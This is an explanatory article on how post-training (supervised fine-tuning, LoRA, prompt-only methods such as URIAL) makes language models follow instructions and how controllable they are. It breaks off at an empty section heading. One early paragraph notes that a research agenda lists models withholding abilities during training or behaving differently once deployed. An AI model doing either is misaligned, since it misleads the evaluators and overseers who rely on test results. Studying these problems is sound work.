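# How post-training makes language models follow instructions, and how far that control can be relied on

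## What a pre-trained model does with an instruction, and what controlling it means

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. This pre-training produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any piece of text but does not reliably carry out requests. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it becomes an assistant that does what people ask. They rely on the same methods to make the assistant refuse dangerous requests and keep to the job a business has given it, but reliable control of this kind is still an open research problem.

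### Continuing text

A language model takes in and produces *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so a whole page comes out one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Modern models have billions to trillions of weights, according to the researcher Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training.

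Pre-training sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in real text. For each token, the training program computes a penalty called the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 1.39 (in natural logarithms) when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning because these help with prediction, but the loss does not measure whether the text satisfies anyone's request.

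A base model treats an instruction as text to continue. If someone types "How should I store fresh tomatoes?", the model may continue with "Can I freeze them whole? Do they ripen faster in a paper bag? How long does an opened tin keep?" On the web, a question like this often appears in a list of frequently asked questions, where the next line is most likely another question. The continuation is therefore a good prediction, even though it doesn't help the person who asked.

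Real base models do much the same. For the teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026), University of New Mexico staff gave the prompt "List three causes of World War I." to the base version of Ministral 3 8B, a small model that the French company Mistral released in December 2025. The model produced the top of a homework-help page, with user names, ID numbers and a date in 2013. O'Connor's lecture slides *Instructions and Alignment* (2025) reproduce two older cases from a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin. An early GPT model, told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued the sentence in English, with the dog crossing the road. Making models larger does not by itself solve the problem, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues argued in *Training language models to follow instructions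 with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

A base model that fails to follow an instruction may still be able to do the task. Given "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", it will very probably produce "Paris", because an answer is the likely continuation in that format. A few worked examples at the top of the prompt bring out more. A model has an ability if some prompt will get the right output from it. Whether an ordinary request gets that output is a separate matter, which people in the field loosely call willingness. Making a model reliably use an ability it already has is called *elicitation*. The failed translation could mean that the model had no ability in French, or only that it was continuing a story. Trying other prompts is the way to find out.

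Post-training does not close the gap permanently. Developers open it on purpose when they train a model to refuse, and it may also open against their wishes. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists models that withhold abilities during training, or behave differently once deployed, among the problems for researchers to work on. A poor test score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

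### Post-training, and who is giving the instructions

The word "post-training" came from OpenAI and reached a wide public with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given at Cornell in November. Lambert divides the work into three kinds of training:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the next-token drill on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants.
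- *Preference tuning* starts from comparisons between answers, by people or by another model, and makes the preferred sort more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) has the model attempt tasks that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and makes whatever passed the check more likely.

Post-training also teaches the model a conversation format. Software takes a list of messages, each labeled with its source, and joins them into one stream of tokens with special markers between the messages. The model still predicts the next token, but after a user's message and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the likely continuation is now an answer. A base model does not reliably interpret these markers, and a post-trained model can do much worse if an application leaves them out.

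Two of the labels matter most. The *user message* is what the person at the keyboard types. The *system message* holds the application builder's standing instructions, which the user normally never sees. A bank's system message might be "Discuss only our accounts, and reply in Spanish", and it would come before every customer's question. According to *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, system instructions take precedence when they conflict with the user's, and developers can now add new system instructions partway through a conversation. The names vary between companies. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI, and the application builder's instructions go under "developer".

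### Three tests of control

*Controllability* is how reliably people can get the behaviour they specify. A model under good control passes three tests:

1. It does what the request asks.
2. It does so on requests, and under conditions, unlike those in its training.
3. Nothing else changes unasked.

How well a model follows a request can depend on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set the same goal at three levels of specificity. For enthusiasm, the least specific level was to sound enthusiastic, the middle one was to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific was to include the word "hooray". The paper tested three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, either by asking in the prompt or by altering the model's internal signals as it ran. Another model graded the outputs from 0 to 4 on a mix of meeting the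 goal, following the instruction and reading fluently. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored around 3 at every level. The best of the internal methods fell from 2.94 at the least specific level to 1.72 at the most specific, and the other two fell almost to zero. The paper's main finding, that control often degrades as requests get more specific, therefore applies mostly to the internal methods. Prompting held up rather well, though the models are old and small, and each trial set only one goal.

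Testing how a model behaves in new conditions is harder than it looks. One way is to train it on many tasks and test it on one that was held back. According to the textbook chapter in O'Connor's slides, though, one popular training collection contains 25 datasets for a single task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Holding back one of those datasets tests very little, so researchers hold back whole families of similar tasks. Even that tests only the kinds of novelty someone thought of. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, from the same British agenda, describes models that achieve low training loss but act unsafely in other conditions, such as when the inputs shift or an adversary picks the worst possible prompt.

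A stricter definition comes from control theory, the engineering field concerned with steering systems such as aircraft. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a system that starts from an opening text *x*₀ and takes an input from the user at each turn. The *reachable set* R(*x*₀, U, *t*) contains every outcome, such as a reply's length or formality, that some series of inputs from the allowed set U can bring about by turn *t*. The model is *controllable* on a set of outcomes Y′ if there is some *t* for which R(*x*₀, U, *t*) = Y′ for every opening *x*₀. For example, a model is not controllable across all levels of formality if a chat that begins in legal prose can reach any level but one that begins in slang can reach only the casual levels. *GenCtrl* also identifies calibration as an assumption behind attempts at control, meaning that the output should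 track the setting the user chose.

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues sample. Divide the possible outcomes into N bins, and ignore any bin that random inputs hit with probability below *p*. Then

*m* ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − *p*))

samples are enough to find all the remaining bins with confidence 1 − δ. With ten bins and both *p* and δ at 0.05, that comes to 104 samples from one opening. The bound needs no knowledge of the model's insides. Applying the method to language models and image generators, they found them seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and called controllability "surprisingly fragile". One limit is worth keeping in mind: the guarantee covers inputs drawn from the distribution the tester chose, and a cleverer wording outside it might still have worked.

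The remaining problem is changes the user didn't ask for. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by having models rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text is a point in space and each request is an arrow from the source to a target. Suppose we consider only difficulty and formality, and the source is at (0.3, 0.3). The user wants the text harder to read but otherwise the same, so the target is (0.7, 0.3). The model's rewrite lands at (0.6, 0.5). It fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase in difficulty, a *miscalibration* of 0.25. It also moved 0.2 in formality, which the user didn't request. Dividing that 0.2 by the total distance moved, 0.36, gives a side-effect score of about 0.55, where 0 is ideal and 1 means that all the movement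 was in dimensions the user didn't ask to change.

Over 2,048 requests, larger models came closer to the requested amount of change: median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion one. Side effects stayed high, with a best median score of 0.718. Changing the prompt did not help, even when it told the model to leave everything else alone. Some side effects are understandable, since difficult prose tends to be formal. But generating many rewrites and keeping the best one reduced the error, so the models were able to produce closer rewrites than they ordinarily did. The gap between ability and use therefore also appears in models that have been through post-training.

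### How the recipe changed

Developers have rebuilt the procedure several times in pursuit of these goals. In 2022 it had three stages. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes InstructGPT as the template that other developers followed. Its first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. In the second, a separate *reward model* learned from people's comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer, using 33,000 prompts. In the third, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

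By 2024, post-training used more data and a new kind of reward. Tülu 3, a fully published recipe, started with about a million examples, most of them written by other models, followed by about a million preference pairs. It ended with a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts, mainly to improve core skills such as mathematics.

Within months, that last step had become the central one. For R1, released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no supervised stage. It used the resulting model to generate more than 100,000 samples of written-out reasoning, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. It then trained this copy with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores levelled off. Next, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, largely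 by filtering the model's own output, and fine-tuned on them; roughly three quarters were reasoning problems. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with learned preferences.

Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then merge them. In its report on MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi described putting a model through supervised fine-tuning, training specialists from it for different domains, and merging them by *distillation*. In this process, a single student model writes answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten. Lambert said in the Cornell talk that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the previous three. Labs disagree about merging, though, and the companies with the strongest models do not publish their full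 procedures, so this history relies on those that do.

### A small change with large and uneven effects

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, said that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training, and that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* later reported a more surprising result. It describes base models that were fine-tuned on a single narrow task, such as writing poems, and then given ordinary requests, such as for recipes or emails. The model trained on poems answered these requests far better than the base model had, though not brilliantly, and it did not answer in verse.

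If pre-training has already left the makings of an assistant in the weights, a little further training might be enough to bring them out. The results may be patchy partly because a few thousand examples don't cover most of the situations a model will meet. But too little training cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2022 announcement, OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem. Post-training has since grown to more than half of the compute at Anthropic and OpenAI combined, according to an estimate Lambert cites, yet in October 2025 OpenAI still said that its production models did not fully match its own specification.

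## Training on examples of instructions and answers

Most post-training recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many papers call *instruction tuning*. It can teach a model to carry out kinds of requests that the training examples did not include. But it is a poor way to teach new facts, and it can make a model more likely to make facts up.

### From an example to an update

The textbook chapter in O'Connor's slides describes four ways of getting examples. People can write both the request and the answer, as 3,000 volunteers did for part of a collection called Aya, but this is slow and costly. More commonly, developers convert existing datasets. For example, a film review labeled "negative" becomes the question "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?" with the answer "No". Developers can also take guidelines written for paid annotators and use them to prompt a language model for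 new examples. Finally, a language model can help at every stage. In one project, a model reworded harmful questions and drafted safe answers, and people reviewed the results. Adding 500 of these examples to a large training set substantially reduced the harmfulness of the tuned models.

Software then puts each example into the model's conversation format, or *chat template*. For the request "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", the answer "Le chien court" goes in the assistant's turn, followed by an end marker. Training on the end marker teaches the model to stop after its answer, whereas a base model would keep writing.

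Unlike the pre-training loss, the standard SFT loss counts only the tokens of the answer. The request serves as context. If example *i* has request *x*ᵢ and answer *y*ᵢ, and |*y*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is

L = − [ Σᵢ Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ₁, …, *y*ᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) ] / Σᵢ |*y*ᵢ|

This is the average of −log *p* over all the answer tokens, so a long answer counts for more than a short one.

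Suppose each French word is one token and the end marker is not counted. The model gives "Le" a probability of 0.2, "chien" 0.5 and "court" 0.1. The three penalties are 1.609, 0.693 and 2.303, which average 1.535. The probabilities multiply to 0.01, so the model would produce this exact answer 1% of the time.

An update changes the weights to make these tokens more likely. The push on each correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is strongest for "court" (0.9) and weakest for "chien" (0.5). If the probabilities rise to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the average loss falls to 1.108 and the chance of the whole answer rises to 3.6%. A real update averages the push over many examples and usually changes each probability much less.

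The loss measures how closely the model matches one particular answer. A different but equally good translation would score badly, and the model learns false answers in the data just as effectively as true ones.

### The experiments that established the method

In 2021 it was unclear whether such training would teach a model to follow instructions in general or only to do the tasks in the training set. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) with a model they called FLAN. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on a cluster, they trained a copy of a 137-billion-parameter base model without that cluster or any closely related ones. For example, the model tested on whether one sentence follows from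 another was not trained to spot paraphrases.

When given only a request, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using whichever template had done best on separate development data. The comparison with its own base model is more informative. The table gives BLEU scores for translation, which measure overlap with a human translation, and the percentage of correct answers for the other tasks.

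| Held-out task | Base model, request only | Base model, 5 or 10 worked examples | FLAN, request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

The base model could already judge reviews, translate from French and answer trivia questions if the prompt included examples. Tuning on other tasks mostly made the examples unnecessary, which is elicitation as described in the previous section. The low scores in the first column are partly due to the prompts, which Wei and colleagues took from the GPT-3 paper without adapting them to this model. The tuning did little for tasks that already looked like text to complete. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven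 tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to.

Much of the benefit of this training came from the instructions themselves. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, the average score over four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Adding the task and dataset name before each input recovered about half of the loss.

A month after FLAN, a large open collaboration published T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). They also used 62 datasets and 12 kinds of task, but they trained one main model and held four kinds of task back from it entirely. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. T0's reported scores are medians over many wordings of each request, while GPT-3's published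 scores came from one wording per dataset. This difference affects the comparison, because when they tried ten wordings with GPT-3 on one dataset, nine gave results close to guessing.

The two projects got different results with small models. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because the training tasks used up the model's capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw gains even at 3 billion parameters, and suggested this was because their base model was pre-trained differently and their prompts were more varied. Later work supported their finding, and developers now routinely fine-tune models of this size.

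In 2022 Chung and colleagues at Google scaled the method up to 1,836 tasks and to models as large as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested the recipe's components on a 3-billion-parameter model. Its held-out tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Given only the question, the model scored 50.3 on MMLU, against 46.1 for the same base model tuned on the next best collection and 49.1 for a rival tuned model 58 times its size. These tests were held out less strictly than FLAN's, because the training data contained many other question-answering tasks.

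### Choosing the examples

These projects all found that training on a greater variety of tasks helps. In FLAN, going from one dataset per cluster to as many as four raised performance on held-out tasks by almost 10% on average. Longpre and colleagues varied the number of training tasks from 8 to the full set and found that each doubling raised held-out scores by about the same amount. Scores on tasks that were in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. A developer who wants a general assistant therefore has reason to train on more tasks than one who only needs the model to perform the tasks it was trained on.

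Some variety can be added to the training data with little extra work. Longpre and colleagues reversed existing examples so that the model wrote a question for a given answer. Leaving these examples out cut the MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7, while leaving the data sources unbalanced cut it from 50.3 to 45.4. The evidence on rewording the instructions is more mixed. Wei and colleagues found that ten templates per dataset did hardly better than one. When Sanh and colleagues went from one per dataset to an average of 5.7, the median score improved on 8 of 11 datasets, possibly because volunteers had written their prompts in a looser and more inventive style.

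The case for using very large numbers of examples is weaker, at least for open-ended conversation. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared training sets of 1,000 examples with sets 52 and 326 times as large and found no significant difference in the quality of the answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. LIMA, a popular set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, is also based on the idea that a small set can be enough.

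People can write the answers, but they are expensive, and a stronger model can produce tens of thousands cheaply. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly, which has 15,011 human-written examples, and another on GPT4-Alpaca, which has 52,002 examples with answers by GPT-4. The copy trained on GPT-4's answers scored higher on school arithmetic problems (56.0 against 50.0) and gave a far higher share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions (60.2% against 32.8%). It was also slightly more likely to write hateful text when prompted to. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in size and topic. A model trained on another's answers can also pick up unrelated traits from it. Even so, developers now mostly use model-written data,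 as the Tülu 3 and DeepSeek recipes show.

Alajrami and colleagues tested what happens when the training instructions are badly written. They took about 123,000 examples and damaged the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. They trained four base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on mixtures with between none and all of the instructions damaged. The damage rarely lowered scores and sometimes raised them a little. Llama 3.1 70B, trained entirely on damaged instructions, scored 78.6 on the normal version of MMLU, against 78.1 after clean training. When the test instructions were also damaged, it scored 72.8 against 71.4. In one case, clean training lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 7B on the damaged version of BBH from 54.9 to 50.6, while training with half of the instructions damaged gave 54.8.

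In FLAN, removing the instructions greatly reduced performance. The two results may be compatible, because "following the Summarize paragraph" still contains the word that identifies the task, and the main tests in Alajrami and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, so a model could often tell what to do without the instruction. In their sample answers, the tuned 70B model coped with typos in "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" but failed when "following" replaced "correct". A developer probably doesn't need to polish every instruction as long as the words that identify the task remain.

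Training can also count the request's tokens in the loss. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted everything except the template's markers. When requests were long and answers short, this could double the tuned model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, in one case from 4.4% to 9.8%. It made no difference on LIMA, which has long answers. The method probably helps by reducing overfitting, because a few short answers are easy to memorise and predicting the requests gives the model something else to learn. Consistent with this, the models had a higher loss on the training data but a lower loss on new data than models trained only on the answers.

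Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave request and answer tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 in the training loss. They trained 525 models, covering 35 settings for each of 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. The standard setting, 0 for the request and 1 for the answer, never had the best average score. The best setting beat it by about 6.55% on average. This overstates the benefit, because picking the best of 35 settings by their test scores will produce some gain by luck alone. In nine of the 15 pairings, the gain was under 5%. Surprisingly, training on the requests alone often improved instruction following over the base model. The standard setting is still a reasonable default for most developers, but a small weight on the request is worth trying when answers are short or examples are few.

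### Copied style and invented facts

A model trained on example answers can learn their style without learning the knowledge behind them. Ghosh and colleagues tested for this by having a tuned model write an answer, feeding the same text to its base model, and measuring how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverged. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned with LoRA, the divergence was 0.48 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. LoRA had mainly changed how sentences began, and the base model would have supplied most of the content anyway. Training all the weights changed the model much more, with divergences of 1.08 and 0.59.

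Full fine-tuning changed the model more than LoRA did, but it did not make the answers better. A model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000. Even on medical questions, the LoRA model did better than a model fully fine-tuned with 52,000 medical examples.

Length was one cause of the errors. LIMA's answers are long and detailed, and a model trained on them writes at length even when it has too little information to fill the answer. When asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, one such model correctly listed the 1916 paper on general relativity, then added papers Einstein never wrote on the quantum theory of the tritium, zinc and silver atoms. To fix this, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers and trained a second model on the short versions. Four human evaluators compared the two models. In 50.5% of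 cases, the long-answer model invented something and the short-answer model did not. In another 11.5%, both answers were accurate and the long one was better because it gave more detail.

Other inventions seem to come from the training examples. When asked for the longest word in English, a model fully fine-tuned on Dolly answered "Hooptown U.S.A." Dolly contains an example about Spokane, Washington, which has that nickname. The same base model, trained on the same data with LoRA, gave the correct 45-letter word. In the answers that evaluators checked, about 72% of the phrases they marked as false or unhelpful also appeared somewhere in the training data. Such matches can occur by chance, particularly for common words, so the evaluators read the matching examples and found that many dealt with related ideas.

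How much of this applies to newer models is less clear. The claim that SFT adds little knowledge has held up fairly well. In Alajrami and colleagues' experiments, tuning on clean data moved Qwen 2.5 72B from 85.7 to 85.8 on MMLU and Llama 3.1 70B from 75.8 to 78.1. However, the experiments all used LoRA-type methods, which are designed to change little in the model. Chatterjee and colleagues found that giving answer tokens full weight was best in only 24% of the combinations of model, dataset and benchmark they tried, which fits the idea that models overfit to the answers.

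Whether SFT makes a model less truthful depends heavily on the training data. Tuning Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4's answers raised its TruthfulQA score from 33.5% to 60.2%, while tuning it on Dolly lowered the score slightly. However, TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, so a model could score well on it and still make up papers by Einstein.

Full training may also be less harmful than Ghosh and colleagues' comparison suggests. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for both methods. It was at least 2.5 times the rate Chatterjee and colleagues used, so full training at a lower rate might have done less damage. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 outperformed every model Ghosh and colleagues trained, which they attributed to preference tuning or to more and better data.

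The loss pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives very low probability, and an answer that depends on a fact the model lacks will contain such tokens. This suggests that training on these answers teaches the model to state specifics confidently when it has no basis for them. Fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers, as DeepSeek did for much of R1's data, should reduce this risk, because the model already gave those answers a reasonable probability.

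## Choosing how much to change: examples, parameters or only the prompt

Supervised fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that a base model already has, and much of what it adds is style. If so, a developer should be able to turn a base model into an assistant by changing very little. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen it should use with people. They used "alignment" to mean little more than making the model a helpful assistant.

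Developers can keep the change small by training on few examples, training few parameters, or leaving the model unchanged and writing a better prompt. All three work surprisingly well for ordinary conversation. They do much worse on mathematics, and researchers disagree about whether that counts against the hypothesis.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of standard language tasks. They wanted varied requests but answers in a consistent voice, so they excluded Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

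Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer more than half the time, but LIMA did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 examples, which was a striking result in 2023.

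In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind had little effect.

A small set of examples teaches a model little about situations the examples barely cover. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the model refusing a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) later tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the LIMA examples. Its score on a toxicity test, where lower is better, rose from 0.77 to 0.86, while Meta's own chat version of the model scored zero.

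### A few parameters

LoRA, the method Ghosh and colleagues compared with full fine-tuning, reduces the number of weights that training can change. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning can alter every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead froze the original matrix *W*₀ and learned an update made from two thin matrices:

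*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The developer picks the rank *r*, which is usually small. For each input, *A* reduces *k* numbers to *r*, and *B* expands those to *d* numbers, which the model adds to the original output. The update therefore depends on only *r* features of the input. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

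A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, *B* and *A* each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, for a total of 65,536 trained numbers, or 0.39% of the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This cut the file a developer has to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W*₀, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

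LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in the LoRA paper's tests, and a rank of one or two was sometimes enough. Most of those tests were narrow tasks, such as classifying sentences or turning a question into a database query, so they may have needed only a small update. LoRA also reduces the work of training by less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. The developer still needs the examples, and every training step still runs the whole model. On GPT-3, training was only about 25% faster than full fine-tuning.

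### Only the prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examines what fine-tuning changes in a model's answers by comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version one token at a time. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

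The base model ranked the post-trained model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Disagreements were most common in the first few tokens. The two models usually agreed on the tokens that carried facts, such as the breed name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length in one answer. The base model could produce that answer by itself when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

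This comparison favors the base model because at every position it continues text that the chat model wrote, so it never has to recover from a bad start of its own. John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford pointed out another problem in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very hard.

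Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect with no training. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before each request to a base model. The text describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant and gives three sample requests with answers. The answers follow a set style, usually restating the question, listing points and closing with a summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

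OpenAI models graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. On Mistral 7B, URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the chat version. On the weaker Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored higher, with 4.47 against URIAL's 4.33. The style of the examples made a big difference. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 when the examples in the prompt were plainly written.

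The averages don't show a weakness in mathematics and programming, where Lin and colleagues said tuning may still be necessary. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B with URIAL correctly answered 4.9% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school word problems, while the chat version answered 23.0%.

### Instruction following without being taught

Hewitt and colleagues went further and tried methods that seem unlikely to produce an assistant. They first fine-tuned models on the LIMA answers with the requests left blank, so the training never linked an answer to a request. They also trained models on one narrow task each, such as the poems mentioned earlier. Finally, they skipped training and adjusted a base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules.

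Another model then judged each result against the same base model fine-tuned normally on LIMA, with a correction for answer length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
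| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

Training on answers alone did nearly as well as normal fine-tuning, possibly because the base model can already match answers to requests. To check, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to the right answer with the probability it gave to the answer to a different request. Llama 2 7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time before any tuning, and 77.4% of the time after normal tuning on LIMA. But the base model gave even more probability to text that was not an answer, such as another question. Training on answers makes all answers more likely, and the model then produces a suitable one because it already favoured suitable answers over others.

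The narrow tasks show that the training answers do not even have to be in the right style. A model trained on mathematics problems gave ordinary answers to most ordinary requests, though it tended to end them with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did. It used the full mathematical format only when a request resembled those examples. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

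The three rules work by giving each possible next token *w* a score *r*(*w*), and then multiplying the base model's probabilities:

*p*(*w*) ∝ *p*_base(*w*) × e^*r*(*w*)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Hewitt's blog post on the work gives the values:

1. The marker that ends an answer gains 15/250 of a point with each token, up to 250 tokens. After 100 tokens its score is 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400.
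2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed adjustment. For example, the opening angle bracket that the chat format uses scores −4, which cuts its weight to about 2% of what it was. Words such as "I" and "should", with which the base model often began to hedge or refuse, also become less likely.
3. Every token already in the answer scores −1.5, which cuts its weight to about a fifth and discourages repetition.

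All three rules were necessary. Removing the first cut the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%, and removing either of the others also lowered it considerably. Even with all three, the win rate was far below the 50% that would mean equal performance, and only one of the paper's three sample answers was really good. Hewitt doubts that fine-tuned models learn these particular rules, and the experiment shows only that a simple change can be enough to make a model follow instructions.

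Hewitt and colleagues caution that Llama 2 may have already seen instructions and answers in its pre-training data. Developers increasingly include these on purpose, and a model that has seen many of them needs less teaching. Llama 2's data is not public, so nobody outside Meta can rule this out. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include instruction data, and its results were similar, which makes this explanation less likely. But the web contains many questions with answers, so every base model has seen some.

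These results mean that it is easy to train a model to follow instructions but hard to restrict it to a single job. A model that a company trains to write recipes may also answer unrelated questions, so Hewitt and colleagues advise testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

### Where a small change falls short

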